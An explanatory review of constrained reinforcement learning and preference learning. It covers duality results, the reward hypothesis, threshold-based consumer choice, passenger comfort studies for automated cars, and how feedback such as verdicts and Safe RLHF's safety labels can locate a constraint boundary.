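In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero in constrained reinforcement learning for a general class of policies. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial how to act over many steps to maximise a reward. The proof implies that constrained problems and weighted ones have the same set of best trade-offs between reward and cost. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates the theorem and concludes that constrained learning seems fundamentally no harder than ordinary learning once the right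 weights have been found. Paternain and colleagues caution that the theorem does not mean the problem can always be solved.

The theorem also has limits. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows a probability in the environment only to within a range and wants a policy that works across the whole range. The duality gap in this example is above zero, and it vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value. A car maker faces similar uncertainty when it doesn't know exactly how other drivers will behave.

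Even with no gap, the right weight is not enough to recover the right behaviour. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) calls the belief that it is enough the "scalarization fallacy". For example, at a weight of 0.75, controllers A and C both score 3.25, and so does every mixture of them. The fair coin is optimal, but so is running A on every ride, with a discomfort of 9 each time. A learner that receives only the weighted reward therefore has no reason to choose the coin over A.

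Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right, and two scores. The goal is to maximise the first score while keeping the average of the second at or above zero. Only one step counts. On the right, the agent has no choice to make and both scores are +1. On the left, it can stay, which gives 0 on both, or move, which gives +1 on the first score and −1 on the second. Suppose the agent starts on the left three quarters of the time. If it always moves from there, the second score averages −0.5, which breaks the limit. If it never moves, both scores average 0.25, so the second is higher than it needs to be. The best policy is to move one third of the time when starting on the left. The second score then averages exactly zero, and the first averages 0.5, twice what it would be if the agent never moved.

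Without constraints, a Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is *deterministic*, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state. In this example, every deterministic policy is worse than the random one. The best policy also depends on how often the agent starts in each state. If it always started on the left, it could never move. Adding the two scores with the correct weight of 1 gives moving a total of zero, the same as staying, so maximizing the combined reward does not require the agent to move a third of the time.

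Szepesvári compares the situation with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move with equal probability, every strategy has the same expected winnings, including always playing rock. But if the opponent can adapt, only the equally random strategy is safe. In the constrained problem, the weight is like the opponent who can adapt, and the solution is the policy that remains good even if somebody readjusts the weight in response.

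This suggests a remedy, which is to let the weight keep changing. Start the car with a weight of 0, and after every ride add 0.1 × (discomfort − 5) to it:

| Ride | Weight | Controller with the highest score | Discomfort | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | A | 9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | C | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | A | 9 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | C | 1 | 0.4 |

From the second ride on, A and C alternate, so the average discomfort tends to 5 and the average reward to 7, as with the coin. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) gives a general version of this method for a broad family of goals that includes constrained problems. One algorithm keeps changing the reward, another learns to maximise the current one, and the average of all the policies found converges to a solution. With suitable algorithms, the bound on the error shrinks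 in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

The same paper proves that some goals in the family can't be expressed as a fixed reward, such as visiting different situations as evenly as possible. Any fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but a goal like this one may not. The paper's title is therefore accurate only if the reward can change during learning, which doesn't help a designer who wants to write one reward and leave it fixed.

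The changing weight never selects B either. It satisfies the limit on average by swinging between a ride that breaks it and one that stays far below it. Ramirez and colleagues report that the plain version of the method also fails to settle on a solution to their sine and cosine problem. A version that damps the swings found the correct x at every limit they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

Random policies raise a further difficulty for cars. Szepesvári notes that engineers may find it hard to justify a system that makes random choices, because people will ask who is accountable for the result and how to explain it. Little randomness is needed, however. With one constraint, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and with n constraints, in at most n. Forbidding randomness altogether makes the problem harder, because even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints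 is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

### Inferring a reward from constrained behaviour

So far the designer has known each controller's discomfort and only had to choose a weight. A preference learner has to infer what people want from what they do. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves two results about what goes wrong when people are obeying a constraint but the learner assumes they are only maximising a reward.

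The first result is that in some problems, every reward the learner could infer has unsafe optimal policies. The proof uses a single state with two actions and two constraints. The constraints forbid taking either action more than half the time, so the only feasible policy is to choose between them with equal probability. The inferred reward must give both actions the same value, because otherwise an expert who follows this policy would do better by always taking the more valuable one. But if the values are equal, always taking the first action is also optimal, and that breaks a constraint.

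This result depends on the learner discarding the demonstrated policy and optimising the inferred reward from scratch. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm instead matches the expert's feature totals, so its policy also comes close to satisfying the constraints if they are linear in those features. It would reproduce the coin toss, at least for the task the expert demonstrated.

For the second result, Lindner, Chen and colleagues prove that several tasks can share the same constraints and still have no single penalty that works when added to the reward of each, even when the learner knows the rewards exactly. They keep the two actions and the two constraints, so the coin is still the only feasible policy. In one task, both actions have a reward of 1. In the other, the first action has a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. No single penalty makes the coin optimal in both tasks, because the first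 task requires the same penalty on both actions, while the second requires the penalty on the second action to be larger by exactly 1.

This statement is stronger than the failure of the three controllers because it covers any penalty that is a function of state and action, not just a fixed multiple of discomfort. It holds because a penalty makes people indifferent between two actions only by cancelling the difference between the actions' rewards, and that difference changes with the task.

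However, both proofs depend on a situation in which people must act at random to stay within the limits, which happens only with constraints on averages. For a constraint on each ride, a shared penalty exists if rewards are bounded and at least one controller is feasible. The designer can subtract a very large number from the reward of every controller that breaks the limit, so that the best feasible controller scores highest in every task. For a drive made of many steps, the penalty would also have to depend on the discomfort accumulated so far, because a jolt that is harmless early in the drive could break the limit later. Learning which controllers to penalize is the same problem as learning the constraint.

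The propositions therefore rule out a general guarantee for inferred rewards, but a car manufacturer cannot use them to work out how often an inferred reward will be unsafe. Lindner, Chen and colleagues proposed learning the constraints from the demonstrations instead, and compared the two approaches in simulated driving.

### The reward hypothesis

These results are part of a wider dispute over whether a single reward can express every goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one number that the agent receives. Szepesvári concludes that this is too limiting for problems with constraints on values. He still recommends research on single rewards, because methods for constrained problems can reuse them with changing weights.

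Whether a reward can express a goal depends on what it means to express one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a goal is just one desired policy, and that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, then some reward always expresses it. The manufacturer could give B a reward of 1 and the other controllers 0. But it would first have to solve the constrained problem to identify B, so the reward would not help find it.

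Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, because in a complicated environment the learner will probably not find the best policy and will have to choose among the rest. Skalse and Abate consider the goal of maximising one reward while keeping another above a limit. Policies that miss the limit rank below those that meet it and are ordered by how close they come. For the three controllers, this ranking is B, then C, then A. A fixed penalty ranks C above A only if its weight is more than 0.75, and B above C only if its weight is less than 0.5, so no weight gives this ranking.

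They prove that this failure is the rule. A single reward can express a goal that combines several rewards only if a fixed weighted sum of those rewards can express it too, and a constrained goal generally can't be written as such a sum. The exceptions are when every policy meets the limit, when no policy meets it, or when the two rewards already rank all policies identically. The proof requires the single reward to rank all policies in the same order as the constrained goal, which is stricter than some uses need. For example, a manufacturer that can evaluate every controller it owns only needs the reward to identify the best one.

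Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, took a different route and asked which properties preferences must have for the hypothesis to be true. They found five, which together are both necessary and sufficient:

- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, a person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence*: if a person prefers an apple to a banana, they also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate, and the same holds for a biased coin.
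- *Continuity*: if a person ranks three prospects from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic conditions for representing preferences by the expected value of a number. The fifth ensures that this number can be built from rewards that each depend only on the latest step.

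A constraint on averages can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show this with four short histories, and the three controllers produce the same reversal. B alone is better than A alone because A breaks the limit. When each is mixed half and half with C, the mixture with B has an average reward of 5 and an average discomfort of 3, while the mixture with A has an average reward of 7 and an average discomfort of 5. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the one with A is now better, even though A and B were mixed with the same alternative in the same proportion.

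An absolute limit on each ride need not cause this reversal, but it conflicts with continuity. Suppose the manufacturer ranks prospects by the chance of a ride over the limit and uses the average reward only to break ties. Then B is best, C is next and A is worst. Continuity requires some gamble between B and A to be exactly as good as C, but no such gamble exists. Any chance of A makes the gamble worse than C, and with no chance of A the gamble is just B, which is better than C. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from trivial cases, a single reward cannot express strict priorities of this kind either.

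How much this counts against the hypothesis depends on whether the conditions describe good preferences. Someone who accepts the conditions can reply that people are making a mistake if they would give up unlimited travel time to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of an uncomfortable ride, and that a large finite penalty describes sensible people better. That reply is plausible for comfort. For a constraint on averages, a defender of constraints can answer that having a budget is reasonable, and that what is worth buying depends on what else one has bought.

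### Finding the weight

Even when a suitable weight exists, someone has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this search is a poor use of effort in deep learning, because each attempt means training a whole neural network. In one experiment, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and finding an acceptable weight by repeatedly narrowing the range took seven training runs. A method that adjusts the weight during training can reach the target in one.

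A second experiment trained a classifier with the constraint that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70 percent. The researchers tried 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50 percent, and the six largest pushed it to 75 percent or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a weight that changes during training, and 15 of them reached the target. At the target, the classifier was 84 percent accurate, compared with 74 percent for the fixed weight that came closest to it. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search could well have found a fixed weight that works, so the experiment is evidence that such a weight is hard to find, not that none exists. Adjusting the weight during training added about 5 percent to the computing time per run in this experiment and under 2 percent in the first.

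Advocates of constraints also argue that constraints improve accountability. An outsider can check a stated limit, and relaxing it is a visible change. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. With a penalty, a developer who wants a language model to give no unsafe responses could end up with one that gives a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, without anyone having decided to make that trade.

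Much of this applies poorly to implicit constraints. The experiments start from a stated limit, such as 50 percent or 70 percent, and compare ways of reaching it. The cookie company has one, but the car manufacturer must estimate its limit from feedback, just as it would have to estimate a weight. The remaining advantage is that a limit, once found, doesn't depend on the scale of the reward.

Ramirez and colleagues answer several objections to their position. Constrained training can oscillate or fail to converge, but they reply that the penalised problem is just as irregular and that choosing the weight only moves the difficulty elsewhere. A model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data, but a penalty offers no better protection. They concede more to the objection that a penalty sometimes describes the problem more accurately. Where people merely want less of something,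 or where the measured quantity is a stand-in with no clear cut-off, a hard limit may divide acceptable from unacceptable more sharply than the problem warrants. They recommend constraints only for non-negotiable requirements, and it is far from clear that a comfortable ride is one.

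## Whether people judge safety and comfort by thresholds

The limit of 5 on discomfort ruled out controller A however fast it was. Real passengers may or may not judge rides this way. Psychologists distinguish *compensatory* judgement, where a gain in one quality can offset a loss in another, as in a weighted sum, from *non-compensatory* judgement, where an option that fails a cut-off is rejected whatever its other qualities. Most of the evidence on how people judge comes from research on shopping, and a smaller body of work covers how people react to being driven.

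### Elimination by aspects

Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, proposed that people choose by eliminating options rather than by adding up a total score for each. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* describe the steps. Each option either has or lacks certain aspects, such as an automatic gearbox or a price under $20,000. The person picks one aspect at random, with important ones more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option remains.

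Suppose a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome are each worth 1,000 to someone, so they choose Paris half the time. If they are offered Paris with an extra dollar or Paris without it, the dollar is the only difference, so they always take it. But the dollar raises their chance of choosing Paris over Rome only to 1,001/2,001, or about 50.02 percent. The logistic formula that many reward learners use cannot reproduce this pattern. If Paris and Rome have equal rewards, and the formula gives a 99 percent chance of choosing Paris with the dollar over Paris without it, it must give the same chance of choosing Paris with the dollar over Rome.

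The theory only partly supports constraints. Because the aspects come up in random order, the same person might reject a car for its price today and keep it tomorrow. It may also be impossible to tell from choices alone which process produced them. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) show that the standard logistic model is a special case of Tversky's. For two options with no aspects in common, the two models give the same probabilities.

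### Screening first, then choosing

*A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules* (Gilbride and Allenby, 2004) fits camera choices with a two-stage model that is closer to the constraint proposal. In the model, people first screen out some cameras, which they never choose, and then weigh the features of the rest. Respondents saw six cameras at a time, described by seven features, and could also choose none. The paper estimates both the screening cut-offs and the feature weights from these choices, without asking respondents which cameras they had ruled out. The model classed 92 percent of respondents as screening on at least one feature.

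That figure does not mean that cut-offs explain 92 percent of choices. It also depends on the model, since a limited number of choices cannot show whether a person would never accept a feature or would only rarely do so. Other studies used different methods, including recording people as they decided. Hauser, Ding and Gaskin (2009), in *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions*, collected the results:

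| Product | Share of people | What they did | Fit compared with a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 92% | Screened on at least one feature | Better |
| Air conditioners | 89% | Screened | Not reported |
| Cars | 86% | Used non-compensatory rules | Not reported |
| Mobile phones | 78% | Used mixed rules | Equal |
| Computers | 58% | Compared one feature at a time, most important first | Equal |
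| Smartphones | 56% | Compared one feature at a time, most important first | Equal |

Which screening rule people use matters for the design of a constraint. A *conjunctive* rule requires every feature to reach its own minimum, while a *disjunctive* rule requires only one good enough feature. Bell, Lee and Russell report in *An Empirical Model of Screening Rule Choice* that the conjunctive rule fitted the camera data better. In *Which decision heuristics are used in consideration set formation?*, Laroche, Kim and Matsui (2003) compared five rules for shortlisting beers and fast-food outlets, including a weighted sum, and found that people used the conjunctive rule most often. Lindner and colleagues' highway simulation instead lets its six features offset one another under a single threshold. Six separate limits would be closer to how these shoppers behaved.

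Researchers also cite a 1978 finding by Hauser as evidence for screening. As *Consider or Choose?* (2023) reports it, people's shortlists explain nearly three-quarters of the variation in their choices, while a model based on preferences alone explains a quarter. This shows that shortlists matter, but not how people make them. A shopper could make one without setting a threshold for any feature, by scoring every product with a weighted sum and keeping the top five.

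### Weighted sums predict almost as well

Hauser and colleagues describe a direct test with hand-held GPS navigators. Respondents said which of 32 navigators they would consider. Researchers fitted twelve statistical models to these answers, then used the models to predict the same people's answers about another 32 navigators. Rules that combine several sets of cut-offs predicted best. An example of such a rule, for cars, is "a hybrid with five seats, or a sporty car that handles well". A weighted sum did almost as well, even though the researchers had chosen conditions that favoured cut-offs.

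One reason is that a weighted sum can imitate a cut-off. If three yes-or-no features have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the second and third together are worth only 3, so they can never make up for the absence of the first. When researchers limited how unequal the weights could be, the weighted sum predicted worse than cut-offs did. The sums in these studies also give each level of a feature its own weight, so the penalty can jump from one level to the next. For example, a price of $400 can count against a product far more than twice as much as a price of $200. The success of such a model is therefore not evidence that people give the same weight to every unit of danger, which is the assumption that failed to select controller B.

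Two models that predict equally well can still imply opposite design choices. In the GPS study, the weighted sum scored the Magellan brand above Garmin, implying that a maker would gain customers by switching to Magellan. In the cut-off model, only 12 percent of people screened on brand, but 82 percent of those wanted Garmin, so the model predicted that the same switch would lose customers. Such reversals may be uncommon. *Exploring Product Solution Differences* (2016) used both kinds of model to design products from real choice data and got comparable designs, which were about equally likely to pass people's screening.

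### How passengers rate a ride

For *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) seated 23 people in half a car on a moving platform. With their eyes closed, the participants felt 136 brief movements forwards, backwards and sideways, with peak accelerations from 0.4 to 2 m/s². They rated each movement's discomfort with a number, using 100 for an average movement and 200 for one twice as bad. Afterwards, they matched numbers on their own scales to seven labels from "excellent" to "terrible" so that the researchers could compare ratings between participants.

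Discomfort rose roughly linearly with acceleration, by about 2.3 labels for each extra 1 m/s². A typical forward movement felt excellent up to 0.28 m/s², good up to 0.89, so-so up to 1.23 and very bad up to 2.12. For sideways movements, each boundary was 0.25 m/s² lower. The researchers suggest the top of the so-so range as a limit for acceptable acceleration, but they chose that point on a scale where discomfort rises gradually. However, they didn't ask participants which rides they would refuse, and someone whose ratings decline steadily could still have a firm point at which they would get out.

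The results for *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, were less consistent. Higher jerk increased discomfort for 6 people and reduced it for 12, and the effects were small. In this experiment, movements with higher jerk were also shorter. Some participants said a brief movement hardly bothered them, while others said a stronger kick was worse, so no single weight on jerk would suit both groups.

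Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024), in *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, tested braking in a real automated car on a closed track. Their 36 passengers rated all three ways of braking as comfortable, including one that peaked at 1.5 m/s², which falls in the "bad" range on the simulator's scale. This may be partly because passengers could see the curves and signs the car slowed for, whereas some simulator participants had said that not knowing what was coming was uncomfortable. Seeing the road is probably not the whole explanation, because a task that took passengers' eyes off it made no difference to their comfort.

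Horn and colleagues review earlier studies, which put comfortable peaks for braking anywhere from 0.5 to 1.3 m/s². In one study, passengers liked a gentle stop with a peak of 0.81 m/s² less than a firmer one with a peak of 1.35 m/s², partly because the gentle braking began too early. Braking may therefore become less comfortable when it is too gentle as well as when it is too hard, and a constraint that is linear in peak braking would miss that. The international standard on vibration also warns that a vibration people find unacceptable in one situation may be "pleasant or exhilarating" in another.

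### Cut-offs that give way

People often relax the limits they state. Hauser and colleagues report mixed success for surveys that ask which features are unacceptable, because respondents later choose products with those features. Swait's 2001 study of rental cars treated stated cut-offs as soft, so that a car could break one and still be chosen, and the model fitted the data better than its rivals. Bell and colleagues let the cut-offs in their model of car buying vary by car as well as by person. They suggest that a buyer might accept lower mileage in return for more power, or because a salesperson played down the mileage.

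People use many cut-offs to save effort. A typical American buyer considers five or six of more than 350 car and truck brands, and Hauser (2014), in *Consideration-set heuristics*, argues that screening by simple rules is rational when there are so many products. But someone who screens to save time has not judged every rejected option unacceptable. In 2008 Buick tied for first place in a study of car dependability, yet about half of American consumers rejected cars from its parent company, General Motors, without evaluating them. A system that learned this rejection as a constraint would never offer them a Buick, even though a computer can easily compare every brand. A shopper whose rule excludes every option also has good reason to loosen it.

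Preferences also depend on the other options available. Simonson and Tversky proposed, and supported with a series of studies, that people find an option more attractive when it lies between two others and less attractive when it is the most extreme. A ride that seems rough beside two gentle ones could therefore seem a fair compromise once a rougher one is added. If people's limit on discomfort also shifts with the options they compare, a threshold learned from one set of controllers may be wrong for another.

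People do trade safety for other things. Drivers exceed the speed limit to save a few minutes, and some workers take dangerous jobs for higher pay. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that kills one more of them annually, they have together accepted $10 million for one expected death. Economists use calculations like this to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. That doesn't mean any of those workers would agree to die for $10 million. People who readily accept small risks in exchange for money or time may still refuse large ones, which is consistent with a threshold well above everyday risks.

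People may also change their objective while a system is learning from them, as Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. They add that the usual methods assume a fixed preference and treat a reversed answer as noise. Ratings can also drift as people reinterpret the scale. The chefs in Google's cookie experiment vetoed fewer odd recipes as time went on, perhaps because their limit moved. If so, averaging their early and late answers would give a limit they held at neither time.

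People can also miss small differences. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, include a *just-noticeable difference* in their model of comparisons, so a person answers that two options are equal when the gap between them is too small to notice. This threshold applies to the difference between options, not to how bad an option may be. If a system only asked a passenger to compare each ride with the previous one, it could make rides rougher in steps too small to notice, and the passenger would keep reporting no change even after the roughness had passed their limit.

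### One limit for many people

A rule such as 95 percent approval adds another complication, because people have different limits. De Winkel and colleagues cite research on Swedish trains in which 20 percent of passengers reported discomfort at a sideways acceleration of 0.84 m/s² and 50 percent at 1.18 m/s². Even if each passenger had a sharp limit, the share who objected would rise gradually as the acceleration increased. So neither a smooth curve for a group nor a threshold for the group is evidence about whether its members have individual thresholds.

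The car's maximum speed depends on what percentage of passengers must find the ride acceptable. If passengers' limits follow a bell curve through those two points, 5 percent would object at about 0.5 m/s². On a flat bend with a radius of 100 metres, a car could then travel at about 39 km/h with 50 percent approval, 33 km/h with 80 percent or 26 km/h with 95 percent. The data don't determine which speed is right. Choosing 95 percent means judging how much delay for everyone is worthwhile to spare a minority discomfort, a kind of trade-off that the constraint seemed to avoid.

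The percentage also leaves out who objects and how strongly. Of the 36 passengers in the braking study, 15 said that reading or using a phone on a winding road usually made them feel sick within five minutes. If the same people make up the dissatisfied 5 percent on every ride, the rule excludes them permanently. It also counts mild annoyance the same as vomiting. A common limit does less harm where groups want the same thing. Peng's thesis on automated driving found that people who seek thrills and people who avoid them both rated a defensive driving style as the most comfortable. But *Study and Analysis of Human Discomfort in Autonomous Vehicles* (Su and Jia, 2024) describes a simulator study in which younger participants preferred familiar driving styles and older ones preferred unfamiliar styles. A separate limit for each passenger would handle such differences better, but the system would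 have to learn each one from far fewer answers.

### Which qualities to treat as constraints

A constraint on comfort implies that once a ride is within the limit, making it smoother has no value. The ride studies contradict this. In the simulator, forward movements that peaked at 0.4 m/s² were typically more comfortable than those that peaked at 0.75 m/s², although both felt good or better. A manufacturer that treats comfort purely as a limit will tend to choose a controller that only just meets it, because the fastest acceptable ride is usually among the roughest. The camera model avoids this problem by letting features count again after the screening. A car designer can do the same by keeping a penalty for discomfort in the reward and adding a limit to exclude rides that passengers would refuse.

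For ordinary acceleration and jerk, the evidence supports a gradual penalty rather than a limit. A limit is easier to justify for features that people reject outright, such as a price above their budget, provided the system checks that they would not make an exception for a good enough offer. Traffic laws are limits regardless of how passengers feel. None of these experiments exposed anyone to a real danger of collision, so they cannot show whether passengers treat that danger as a threshold. A manufacturer that sets a maximum collision rate therefore has to justify it on other grounds.

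## What feedback reveals about the boundary

If a passenger has a firm limit on discomfort, whether a learner can find it depends on what the manufacturer asks. The table lists five kinds of answer about controllers A and B from the earlier example.

| Feedback | Example | What it shows about the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical rating | B's discomfort is 6 out of 10 | Nothing, unless the scale marks where the limit is |
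| Yes-or-no verdict | A is unacceptable | A is over the limit |
| Ordered category | B is "unpleasant but tolerable" | B is within the limit, though perhaps not by much |
| Comparison | A is worse than B | Nothing by itself, but if B is over the limit, so is A |
| Stop | The passenger halts A after two minutes | The ride passed the limit at about that moment |

### Why comparisons cannot locate a threshold

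As in the reward models, the probability that a person finds A worse than B depends only on a difference, here the difference in constraint value, c(A) − c(B). Now add the same constant k to every constraint value:

(c(A) + k) − (c(B) + k) = c(A) − c(B)

Adding a constant k to c(x) for every option leaves all choice probabilities the same, but it can change which options are feasible, because an option must now satisfy c(x) + k ≤ τ instead of c(x) ≤ τ. The three controllers have discomforts of 9, 5 and 1. If the true values were 12, 8 and 4, passengers would answer every comparison with the same probabilities. With a limit of 5, B is feasible if its discomfort is 5 but infeasible if it is 8.

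More elaborate comparisons have the same problem. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) also covers picking the best of many options, ranking them, and saying how strongly one is preferred. As long as the answers depend only on differences in score, a constant added to every score cancels out.

When the threshold is unknown too, the learner only needs to learn the difference c(x) − τ. Lindner and colleagues treat an unknown threshold as a constant shift, which amounts to giving every arm an extra feature equal to 1 and learning its weight. Comparing two arms gives no information about that weight, because the feature is the same for both. Some of the feedback must therefore be a judgement of a single arm.

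Comparisons can still reduce the number of verdicts needed. A complete ranking of 1,000 controllers by discomfort leaves 1,001 places where the limit could fall. If the passenger answers without error, ten yes-or-no verdicts are enough to find it, since each one halves the remaining possibilities.

Some comparison questions can show whether an option is acceptable because they compare every option with the same fixed alternative. For example, if a passenger is asked "Would you rather take this ride or get out and walk?" and would rather walk, the ride is over the limit.

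A numerical rating contains more detail than a comparison, but it shows where the limit is only if the scale is tied to that limit. One passenger may accept a ride that they rate 7 out of 10 for discomfort, while another gets out at 5. Lindner and colleagues' theory assumes noisy readings of the constraint value relative to the threshold, which a rating scale could provide if its zero meant "only just acceptable". Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, prefer yes-or-no labels because earlier research found numerical feedback less consistent.

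### Verdicts as noisy constraint values

In the driving simulation, Lindner and colleagues replace numerical readings with yes-or-no verdicts. They scale the constraint values to lie between −1 and 1, with the threshold at 0, and assume

P(unacceptable) = (score + 1) / 2

A ride with a score of −1 is always acceptable, a ride with a score of 1 never is, and a ride exactly at the threshold gets each verdict half the time. If the learner records "unacceptable" as +1 and "acceptable" as −1, and P is the probability of an "unacceptable" verdict, the average verdict is P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1, which equals the score. Each verdict is therefore the true constraint value plus bounded noise that averages zero. Lindner and colleagues' proofs allow such noise, so their guarantees also hold for verdicts.

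A single verdict is noisy, however. Its variance is 1 − score², which is highest at the threshold, where the learner most needs precision. The standard deviation there is 1, compared with 0.05 for the numerical readings in Lindner and colleagues' synthetic experiments. The learner would have to average 400 verdicts at the threshold to match the precision of one such reading.

Suppose a ride has a score of 0.1, so that 55 percent of verdicts are "unacceptable". Estimating that share to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes (1.96 / 0.05)² × 0.25 ≈ 384 verdicts. The resulting interval would exclude 50 percent only about half the time. Raising that to 80 percent of the time takes about 780 verdicts. If the true share is 51 percent, both counts are 25 times as large. A learner with feature vectors can use fewer verdicts per controller, because each verdict is also evidence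 about the other controllers.

The scaling assumes something about how often people reject a controller. Relative to the limit of 5, controller A has a score of 4 and C has a score of −4. Dividing by 4 fits both into the allowed range, and the formula predicts that passengers will always reject A. If the manufacturer adds a terrible controller with a discomfort of 45, it has to divide by 40. The formula then predicts that passengers will reject A only 55 percent of the time, although A's ride hasn't changed. The model fits real passengers only if their rejection rates happen to be linear in the features.

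This model is also in tension with the reason for using constraints. It puts the boundary where a person answers "unacceptable" half the time. But someone with a sharp cut-off would reject a ride just above it nearly every time, so a few verdicts would show that the ride is over the cut-off. Hundreds may be necessary if a passenger gives mixed answers about the same ride, but mixed answers are evidence that the passenger has no sharp cut-off.

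When passengers have different limits, the 50 percent line is the median passenger's limit, which is unlikely to satisfy a manufacturer. Requiring 95 percent approval puts the threshold at a score of −0.9.

A logistic formula can describe both sharp and gradual limits:

P(unacceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c(x) − τ) / s))

Here s sets how gradually the probability changes around the threshold. For a ride 0.1 above the threshold, the probability is 55 percent if s = 0.5, 73 percent if s = 0.1 and over 99.9 percent if s = 0.01. The drawbacks are that the learner has to know or estimate s and that the average verdict is no longer linear in the features.

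### Ordered categories and the region of avoidance

With more than two possible answers, a person can mark the limit and also rate the acceptable options. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) used this kind of feedback to study an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that walks for people with paralysed legs. Wearers rated each gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good". "Very bad" meant that the gait felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that the wearer never wanted to repeat it, and the gaits in this category made up the *region of avoidance*. Wearers could also say whether they preferred the current gait to the previous one.

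The method models the wearer's *utility*, a score that is higher for better gaits, as a Gaussian process f. Three cut-offs, b₁ < b₂ < b₃, divide the utility scale into the four categories, and b₁ is the edge of the region of avoidance. The probability of a label y is

P(y) = g((b_y − f(x)) / s) − g((b_(y−1) − f(x)) / s)

where g is the logistic function, s is the amount of noise, and the outermost cut-offs, b₀ and b₄, are minus and plus infinity. Suppose the cut-offs are 0, 1 and 2, the noise is 0.25 and a gait has a utility of 0.5. The wearer will call it bad with a probability of 76 percent, and very bad or neutral with a probability of 12 percent each.

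A label from four categories can yield up to two bits of information, twice the maximum for a comparison. But a comparison can distinguish two gaits in the same category.

Li and colleagues set the cut-offs and noise levels in advance instead of estimating them. Fixing b₁ matters little, because utility has no natural zero and the labels move the estimated utilities above or below b₁. Fixing the gaps between the cut-offs is a stronger assumption because it determines how much better a gait must be to move from "bad" to "neutral".

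In each round, the method draws 500 gaits at random and discards those that are too likely to be in the region of avoidance. It keeps a gait if its predicted utility plus 0.45 standard deviations is above b₁, so it may try one that has only about a one-in-three chance of being tolerable. It then picks the remaining gait whose label and comparison should be most informative. Li and colleagues accept occasional bad trials in order to learn faster, since they consider such trials tolerable in this setting.

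Three people without disabilities took part in a test of the method, and two of them had used the exoskeleton before. The 1,750 possible gaits differed in step length, step duration, and how far the pelvis rolled and pitched. Each person tried 30 gaits for training and then 10 more to test the predictions, without being told of the change. Most predictions were within one category of the person's answer.

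Predicting within one category is easy when there are only four. Always predicting "neutral" would achieve it unless the answer was "very bad". To spare the wearers, the test also left out gaits that the model predicted to be very bad. It could therefore reveal intolerable gaits that the model had accepted, but not tolerable ones that it had wrongly excluded. However, 30 trials cover less than 2 percent of the gaits, and Li and colleagues expect accuracy to improve with more trials. They also report that the labels were very noisy.

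All three people strongly disliked the gaits with the least pelvis roll and the least pelvis pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration.

### A zero point for harm

Researchers use a similar mix of comparisons and verdicts to train language models. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, usually fits a single reward model to people's comparisons of answers and then trains the language model to score highly on it. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, safe meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

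The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, which does not need a zero point because the system only tries to make the reward as large as possible. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together train a *cost model* C. For a pair in which answer 1 is the more harmful, training minimises

−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

where σ is the logistic function and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term rewards correct rankings and the other two reward correct labels. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero. It plays the same role as walking does for the car passenger.

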